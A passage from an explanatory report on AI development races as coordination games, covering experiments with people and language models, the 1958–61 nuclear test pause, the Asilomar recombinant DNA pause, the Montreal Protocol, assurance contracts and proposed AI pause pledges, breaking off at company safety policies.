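Role-playing exercises give some independent support. In Intelligence Rising, a game academics have run since 2019, people play company executives and government leaders. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that companies generally end up racing, and that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Unlike the players in the experiment, these players can negotiate and threaten, but the game doesn't control their incentives closely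 enough to isolate the effect of trailing.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues compared the human players with seven language models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 56% for people, and between 73% and 83% for the Gemini models.

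The next table gives unsafe choices by maximum risk for people and for the five models with published figures at each level.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, whereas the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly, choosing Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either. If so, it found the better joint outcome at all three levels, since two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones at 10% and much worse at 60% and 90%. But a model that plays safe against its own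 copy will usually face an opponent that also plays safe, whereas a rival that took a single unsafe step could still have won the prize.

GPT-5.4-nano's average rate of unsafe play was close to that of people, but it chose its moves differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice and among the weakest predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied more. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model could therefore match the average rate of unsafe play and still miss the cautious and reckless individuals who determine whether a group can coordinate.

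The researchers' instructions to the models described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made no difference. If companies delegated such decisions to AI agents, the wording of their instructions could matter more than the payoffs.

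Some of this behaviour may reflect poor understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Its rate of unsafe play also ranged from zero to about a third when the researchers changed the story but kept the rules the same. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the comparison, and larger models may well understand the game better.

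### Three to five companies

Safe play is harder to sustain when more companies share the same revenue and prize. By the method used above for two players, joint safe play is an equilibrium only when the maximum risk is above about 69% with three companies and 83% with five. Joint unsafe play is an equilibrium at any maximum risk below 100%, because a company that plays safe alone earns nothing in a three-company game and loses money in a game with four or five. At a maximum risk of 60%, the game is a stag hunt for two companies but a prisoner's dilemma for three or more.

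Han and colleagues found a similar effect in their evolutionary model. When the prize was large and could be won soon, the risk needed to keep most developers acting safely rose from 78% with two developers to 94% with five, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one who ignores safety and wins.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew, and neither changed much with the maximum risk. Both had largely ignored risk in two-player races, so these results are weak evidence of how people or companies would respond to more rivals. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

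Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models either. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Positions were not randomly assigned, so this may be because its unsafe choices had put it in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played almost the same in every position.

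### If the danger fell on everyone

The main limitation of both studies is that a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk. A real disaster caused by advanced AI could also destroy companies that had been cautious.

If a setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, the lower cutoff would stay at 51.5%, because the payoffs that determine it wouldn't change. But a lone safe player would get 5.4(1 − *r*) instead of a certain 5.4. A player with an unsafe rival would get 68(1 − *r*) by staying unsafe, and so would never gain by switching to Safe. The range in which only safe play is stable would disappear. The trust threshold would rise from 68% to 71% at a maximum risk of 60%, and from 3% to 12% at 90%.

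By this reasoning, the experiment's players play more safely under private risk than they would if they faced a common disaster. Han and colleagues found a compatible result when they let a setback harm the safe players too. Unsafe play hardly changed in short races, where the prize matters most, but became more common in long ones, where earnings along the way matter more. The experiment's race is closer to the short kind, so the bias may be small. The experiment's unsafe winner also bears all the danger it creates, whereas each lab in the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

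The top range can still exist when the disaster is shared, if slowing down reduces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that slows down removes the danger for a while. In the race game, a company that plays safe alone is behind and cannot make its rival's technology less dangerous.

The bias could reverse if a second unsafe company added a separate danger. Two unsafe companies with a maximum risk of 60% would then both survive only 16% of the time, and the trust threshold would fall to 46%. People who care about others might also be more careful if their choices could ruin a stranger, which was impossible in the experiment.

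*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of game, in which the loss falls on everyone. Six players each started with 40 units and could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a disaster could destroy everyone's savings, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. When that probability is between 50% and 100%, the game is a stag hunt, because contributing nothing and just reaching the target are both equilibria and the second is better for the group. In earlier experiments, groups of people reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

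Four of the five language models in the study contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing was a pure loss. Several could correctly identify the choice with the higher payoff, but their contributions hardly changed. Such models look highly cooperative when they play with copies of themselves, but in groups that mixed two models, one player that stopped contributing in the last round could make everyone miss the target.

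## Two earlier pauses: nuclear tests and recombinant DNA

Governments and scientists have paused dangerous work before, though no authority required it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had no treaty binding them, but they held no nuclear tests from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1974 molecular biologists put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they later replaced this pause with rules.

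A country that kept testing nuclear weapons or a laboratory that kept experimenting with recombinant DNA could not fall behind, so it was safe from exploitation. But it still risked technological disaster, through radioactive fallout and perhaps nuclear war in the first case and an escaped microbe in the second.

### Stopping without a treaty

The three countries held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified American documents. Fallout from one American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member, and opposition to testing grew around the world.

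At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing unilaterally, which put pressure on the American government to follow. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. This was a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if others act too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all carried out more tests before the deadline.

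The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the deadline. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this released the United States from its offer but that the country would still refrain from testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests stopped, and the pause lasted almost three years. Under Skyrms's Trigger strategy, the United States would have resumed testing for good in the first week. Eisenhower acted more like the members of the student firms who kept cooperating after others lapsed, which let their firms recover.

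### Earthquakes and inspections

An explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground one can look like an earthquake. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that new American data showed many more earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the question. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had expected the Soviets to see the change as a breach of faith. The new data were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was highly classified, so it took several years for anyone to find the error.

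American opponents of a ban also worked out ways a country could cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that a huge underground cavity could muffle an explosion. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could produce a signal as small as that of a half-kiloton one. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests. Few people thought the method practical, since even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. But nobody could refute the theory, and Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

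The two sides then bargained for three years over how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections dropped from the talks | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test site, 20 inspections would give them about a two-thirds chance of catching a country that held five secret tests in a year, while three would give them about a 14% chance. But if there were only 25 unexplained tremors a year, five inspections would cover a fifth of them. In early 1963, President John F. Kennedy had authorised his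 negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not go above three.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called inspection espionage. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also says that inspections might have revealed that the Soviet Union had greatly exaggerated how many weapons it could deliver. An inspection that proved Soviet compliance could therefore also have shown the United States how far behind the Soviet Union was.

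The sides came closest in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on the outline of a treaty banning all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt to those as well. They were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris that May. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before the summit, and the summit collapsed.

### How the pause ended

By then the United States had no formal commitment to the pause. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that the moratorium would expire on 31 December. He considered the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to give notice first. From January 1960 the pause continued with no end date or agreed conditions.

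In February 1960 France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first nuclear weapon in the Sahara. The other three countries did not respond with tests of their own, so the pause did not end at once. But Khrushchev counted French weapons as part of the Western arsenal, and in May 1961 the Soviet government warned that it might resume testing if France continued. A chronology hosted by ICAAD, an advocacy group, records an American diplomat's reply that France had not tested since that warning. The French tests may have weakened Soviet interest in the pause, but they do not explain why it ended when it did.

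American officials were also losing confidence. In April 1961 the director of the CIA told Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small Soviet test. At a meeting in May, scientists and defence officials felt that the United States had to move forward because "we don't know what others will do".

Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, discussed the problem with Khrushchev on 26 July. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), McCloy said that the Soviet Union might gain if it alone tested, that the balance would hold if neither side did, and that nobody could predict the result if both did. He did not say what the United States would gain by testing alone, the payoff that distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. His main worry was how each side could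 convince the other that it was not testing.

Khrushchev answered that his conscience was clear and that he had so far resisted weapons designers who were pressing him to test. This assurance to McCloy was non-binding and misleading. Two weeks earlier, on 10 July, he had told a meeting of Soviet scientists that tests would resume. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only one at that meeting to object openly. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. In the version quoted by sakharov.space, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

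The Soviet Union announced on 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first weapon on 1 September. American sensors detected it almost immediately. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspections. After the third Soviet explosion, on 5 September, Kennedy ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations.

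The United States detected the Soviet resumption quickly but could not quickly match it. The first American test, on 15 September, had a yield of 2.6 kilotons, while analysts had estimated the first Soviet one at about 150. The United States did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. The Soviet Union had spent months preparing its test site while the pause was still in force. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the important delay is the time a firm takes to notice what its rival has done, but here most of the delay came after detection, because the United States was not ready to test.

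### A ban on the tests each side could see

Khrushchev rejected a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961 and again in August 1962, but accepted nearly the same terms in July 1963. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections when talks opened in Moscow. The negotiators then turned to a treaty that required no inspections. The Soviet, American and British governments signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but allowed them underground.

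In his televised address *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy explained that only underground tests required on-site inspection, since explosions in the air or water "produce unmistakable signs". The treaty therefore banned only tests "that we ourselves can police".

This made the treaty easier to trust. A country that tested in the atmosphere would be found out at once, so it could gain little before its rivals responded. A country that kept the treaty while another broke it would also lose less than in 1961, because its laboratories could keep testing underground and stay ready. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had opposed a full ban, supported this treaty on the condition that testing continue and monitoring improve.

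The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign, and together they held more than 70 atmospheric tests afterward. The three original parties kept to the treaty anyway. They could tolerate two holdouts that were far behind them, but they might not have tolerated one that was their equal.

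### Was the Soviet Union in a stag hunt?

A joint pause tends to preserve whatever lead already exists. In March 1958 an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe predicted that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. In 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States because it would preserve the American lead, and the Soviet Union had good reason to think so too.

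According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), Khrushchev told Jawaharlal Nehru a week after the first explosion that the Soviet Union had held fewer tests than the Western powers and that "we should be stronger than them". He added that a test ban would not prevent war, since both sides would go on building bombs. If he meant this, he preferred both sides testing to both sides pausing, as players in a deadlock do, and better inspections or more trust would not have changed his mind.

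But Khrushchev was defending an unpopular decision to a critic of nuclear tests, and he had kept to the pause for almost three years. He also had reasons to want a ban, including fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. An American intelligence assessment, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), suggested that Soviet interest in a treaty had faded by the spring of 1961. It attributed the resumption to a military need for new weapons and a wish to show strength in the dispute over West Berlin. It also judged that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. Khrushchev's talk with McCloy supports that judgment, since he mentioned telling his scientists that the Americans might start testing "and thereby help us".

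The Soviet payoffs may have changed. In 1958 a pause earned the Soviet Union political credit and required it to give up little. By 1961 its designers had new weapons to test, and Khrushchev wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin. By 1963 it had completed two years of heavy testing, including a 50-megaton explosion, and had been through the Cuban missile crisis, so it had more to gain from a ban and less to lose. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but the Soviet records of these two conversations are not enough to establish what Khrushchev wanted. The American side was also divided. The Joint Chiefs believed that only continued testing could secure superiority, so in their view the United States was not in a stag hunt either.

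### The biologists' pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might spread an infection or a cancer gene.

Concern about recombinant DNA began within a small community. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Paul Berg of Stanford University lectured on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to that of a bacterial virus. About eighty people argued about the hazards over beer until midnight.

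On 26 July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, and also in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, they asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. They said a third type, which put other animal DNA into plasmids, should "not be undertaken lightly". Later accounts often make the request sound broader. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, for instance, calls it a moratorium on experiments involving recombinant DNA, but the request allowed much of that work to continue.

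The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method of copying genes in bacteria. They were among the people best placed to race ahead, so their signatures meant more than those of scientists with nothing to give up. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. He was hardly a neutral witness, and nobody inspected laboratories, but no well-documented breach has come to light.

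The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Before the meeting, three working groups assessed the risks of different kinds of experiment. The participants agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Most of the deferred work could then restart under suitable precautions.

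In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this idea into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. They still prohibited a few experiments. They applied to scientists who took the agency's money but not to private companies.

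### Why one pause ended in rules and the other in a breach

Only three governments had to keep the nuclear pause, whereas the biologists' pause depended on laboratories in many countries. The arithmetic in the first section implies that the larger group was more likely to fail, but it assumes that one racer who went ahead would ruin the pause for everyone. A biologist who waited while another laboratory went ahead might lose credit for a discovery, but would still have a career and other experiments to do. Kennedy's advisers, by contrast, thought the Soviet Union could gain an overall military advantage within two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere.

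A forbidden recombinant DNA experiment was much easier to hide than an atmospheric nuclear test. But academic biologists worked for recognition, which they could get only by publishing, while a government could use the results of a secret test without telling anybody.

This protection weakened as the work became valuable in other ways. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public did not learn of the breach until that September, when *Science* reported it.

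The biologists' pause was also meant to last only until the Asilomar meeting, seven months after the Berg letter, and the rules that followed gave most laboratories a way to continue. The nuclear powers were waiting for a treaty that might never come, and after 1959 they had no deadline for renewing or replacing their pause. Even so, it lasted 34 months, almost five times as long as the biologists' pause, so the biologists succeeded partly because they had asked little of one another.

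The biologists' stakes may have been too small for a stag hunt. In the first section's table, a company that pauses alone gets 0. If it got 3 instead, it would do better to pause whatever its rival did, and trust would not matter. Many biologists may have been in that position, since they had only a few months' priority to lose and an accident would probably have infected people in their own laboratories first. They also shared an interest in showing the public that they could regulate themselves. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, shows that scientists already disliked the term "genetic engineering" because of its sinister associations.

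The pause also did nothing about biological weapons, the part of biology that most resembled an arms race. The organisers of Asilomar left them off the agenda, an omission that the historian Susan Wright has criticised. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons and continued it for more than a decade.

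## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, cut countries off from part of world trade if they refused to join. The pauses by the nuclear powers and the biologists had no penalty for those who stayed out. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and air conditioners and destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

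A country that cut its CFCs made everyone a little safer from ozone depletion, but factories abroad could take over the business it gave up. Economists call this leakage, and it also undoes some of the good that the cuts achieve.

### Three clauses

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK government text, 1990) required members to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and to 50% from 1998. The treaty would enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. A government could therefore ratify early without risking having to cut alone.

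Mexico ratified in March 1988 and the United States in April. Seven members of the European Community and the Community itself ratified on 16 December. By the end of the year 29 states had ratified, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed. The treaty let the Community's members pool their consumption limits only if all twelve joined, and the last ratified on 30 December.

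The second clause restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and bans on products containing the chemicals were to follow. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members, and other members had to count such exports as their own consumption. A non-member could escape the import bans if it supplied data and the members agreed it was complying anyway.

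The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but in 1987 it offered them only general promises of aid. An amendment agreed in 1990 added a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). China and India are not among the signatories and members listed in the British text of March 1990, but both joined later. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, and that CFCs were gone from developed countries by 1995 and elsewhere by 2010.

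### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade clause changed the kind of game countries were playing. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how with a model of five countries. A country that cuts its pollution gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that keeps polluting saves 5 but forgoes its own benefit of 2, so it gains 3 whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by polluting even though all five would be better off if they all cut.

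Suppose free trade with each partner is worth 3. If the countries link trade to pollution, those that cut pollution keep free trade only with one another, and the rest retaliate with tariffs of their own. The table shows one country's payoff.

| Other countries that cut | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No link:** cut | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| **No link:** pollute | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
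| **Trade link:** cut | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| **Trade link:** pollute | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

With the link, a country does better by cutting if at least three of the other four cut, and better by polluting if two or fewer cut. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with a tipping point between two and three other countries cutting. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process in the refrigerant market, which shrank for countries outside the treaty as others joined.

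The link doesn't always help. If free trade with each partner is worth 1, a country gains by cutting only if all four others also cut. If it is worth less than 0.75, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Even when the link creates a stag hunt, Barrett and Dannenberg prove that staying out is risk-dominant if outsiders can retaliate, because the tipping point is then always more than half of the other countries.

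That is why the rule on entry into force matters. If the treaty binds nobody until membership has passed the tipping point, a country cannot lose by signing, and once the treaty is in force, every country still outside wants to join. Barrett and Dannenberg think Montreal's threshold worked this way.

They tested the idea on German students in groups of five, using the payoffs from the model. In one version, a single vote was enough to link the two issues, and everyone could still choose to cut or pollute. In another, the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to cut. When trade was worth 1, all 20 groups in the first version tried the link, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. In the second version, only 15 of 20 groups tried it, some of them late, but nearly everyone in those groups cut. A third version kept the higher number of votes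 but dropped the obligation to cut, and its groups did no better than those in the first, so a show of support was not enough without the obligation.

### Cheap substitutes

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, drawing on work by Sunstein, offers a rival explanation. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, scientists agreed about the cause of the damage, and most countries expected to gain more from cutting CFCs than they would spend. Some influential countries expected to gain even if they acted alone, so they didn't need to trust anyone else to cut, which was perhaps also true of many of the biologists.

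Barrett accepts much of this. He points out that the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty gave them new markets as it closed the market for CFCs. But he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

Members never had to impose the trade bans. Barrett infers that the threat was credible, because members would have wanted to carry it out to prevent leakage, but the bans would also have gone unused if nobody had needed the threat. The order in which countries ratified is better evidence that the threat mattered. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, who found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. Cheap substitutes alone would not explain that. Some countries may have had enough to gain from acting alone, while others may have joined because they would otherwise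 have lost trade or because the fund paid their costs.

Barrett's comparison with climate policy suggests that a threshold does little by itself. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also took effect only after enough countries had ratified it, but it had no effective penalty for staying out and changed behaviour little. Before the Kyoto talks, European governments offered to cut emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same. The others refused, and Europe settled for 8%. A country that gains by polluting, whatever others do, has no reason to match such an offer unless refusing would cancel the deal or bring some other loss.

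### Pledges that bind only if others sign

When commitments are conditional, one refusal can cancel the whole deal. Suppose each company in the 4, 3, 2, 0 example can sign an enforceable pledge to pause if the other also signs, and that any company not bound to pause will race.

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company signs** | 4 | 2 |
| **Company refuses** | 2 | 2 |

If only one company signs, its pledge never takes effect, so it races and gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get for pausing alone. Signing therefore can't lower a company's payoff and may raise it by 2. Without the pledge, a company had to be two-thirds confident that its rival would pause before it would pause too.

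The pledge also works in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a deadlock. If a lone racer would get 5, the table above stays the same, because nobody can legally race against a rival that has paused. But each company would then gain 1 by breaking the pledge, so the penalty has to be more than 1.

Economists call this an assurance contract. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps to build it gets 900 if it is finished, but loses 100 if too few others help. One who stays at home while the others finish it gets 950. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up, nobody risks wasted effort, but a resident can still get more by staying at home while others build. If the mayor requires everybody to turn up, any absence cancels the dike, so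 nobody can get 950 by staying at home.

There are now two equilibria, one in which everyone helps and one in which nobody does. A resident who expects the others to stay at home gains nothing by turning up, and the walk to the town hall may put him off. The companies face the same difficulty. If signing costs 0.1 in lawyers' fees, a company will sign only if it thinks its rival is at least 5% likely to sign. That threshold is much lower than two thirds, but some pairs of companies may not trust each other even that much.

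### Paying those who sign

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract. If enough people sign, each signer pays *S* and receives a good worth *V*. If too few sign, the organiser pays each signer a bonus *F*. When the contract needs everyone's signature and *V* is greater than *S*, signing is always the better choice, because a signer gains *V* − *S* if all the others sign and *F* if they don't, while a person who refuses gets nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example with a good worth $100 and a contribution of $80, so a signer gains either $20 or the bonus. Since everybody signs, the organiser never has to pay the bonus.

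A small bonus would be enough to get both companies to sign. If an organiser offered 0.2 to a company that signed alone, then after legal fees signing would be worth 3.9 if the other company also signed and 2.1 if it didn't, while refusing would be worth 2. Cato Unbound also reports that such contracts increased the supply of public goods in a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas. Tabarrok has since worked with both of them, and he writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses have worked in their laboratory tests.

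But the organiser has to know roughly what the signers want. Tabarrok considers a large group whose members value the good at anything from zero to some maximum, with every value equally likely. An organiser who sets the terms to maximise profit then gets enough signatures only half the time. And if the good is worth less to the signers than they must pay, in equilibrium exactly one too few sign, and those who did sign collect the bonus. An organiser who mistook a deadlock for a stag hunt could lose money in the same way, if one company signed for the bonus and the other refused.

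### What an AI pledge would need

A conditional pledge needs an act that others can check. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to report each year how many tonnes of chemicals they produced, imported and exported. AI development is harder to define. Anthropic expects that it would pause if its main rivals verifiably did. In an essay discussed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), it wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

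It also needs a penalty for breach. As *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* points out, conditional promises are cheap talk if the parties are free to break them. Montreal's original text dealt more firmly with outsiders than with members who cheated, whose treatment it left to a later meeting. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 in the next period. But Barrett notes that the country could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to one.

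An enforceable pledge may be illegal for American AI companies. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks purely voluntary pauses would raise little legal concern. But a formal agreement might count as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which American courts usually condemn without considering the reasons. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but the commitments and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an illegal agreement. The risk of litigation and triple damages means signing is no longer free. In the example, an expected legal cost above 2 would deter a company even if it were certain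 its rival would sign. A law requiring the pause would remove most of this problem, though Felstead sees no sign that one is coming soon.

The threshold must also include everyone who could spoil the result. The Montreal Protocol could take effect with countries that accounted for two thirds of consumption because the others could do only part of the damage, and the trade bans gave them a reason to join. If a single AI developer can cause a disaster for all, the pledge has to cover every developer close to the frontier. Each of them then has a veto, so the more companies there are, the less likely the pledge is to take effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests widening support for a halt by appealing to people who worry about unemployment or misuse, even if they don't fear losing control of AI.

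Individual researchers could make the pledge instead of their companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that they promise to stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at all the leading companies do the same. A website would keep their names secret until enough had signed, so signing would carry little risk. But once the pledge took effect, they could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers could lose their American visas. Nothing in the proposal would force the other signers to keep their promise. One reader estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would also need researchers from companies such as xAI.

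### Giving away the prize

A pledge can also reduce the reward for winning without requiring anyone to pause. One example is the promise to give away profits that Bova and colleagues modelled, which is also an assurance contract. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the windfall clause, which would send the money to good causes. In one version of the model, two firms each consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The model's formula gives a disaster risk of about 23% without a pledge and zero if both firms pledge the whole windfall. Each firm is better off signing if it values the donations at least about 60% as much as winning and keeping the money. Firms become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous.

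Bova and colleagues also found that firms rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead, although the leader would prefer a weaker one. Their model assumes that the winner pays, but the payment is due only after one company has become extraordinarily rich, when it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A pledge to pause is easier to enforce in this respect, because rivals and governments may be able to detect a breach before anyone has won.

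## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Several leading AI companies publish policies on how they will guard against catastrophic risks from their models, and some of these policies change if a competitor is less careful. Unlike the parties to the contracts in the previous section, each company writes its own promises, decides whether a rival has met the condition, and can rewrite the policy later. A clause that lets a company match a careless rival helps protect the company from exploitation, but can increase the risk of technological disaster.

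### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) announced the second version of the company's policy, which tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too.

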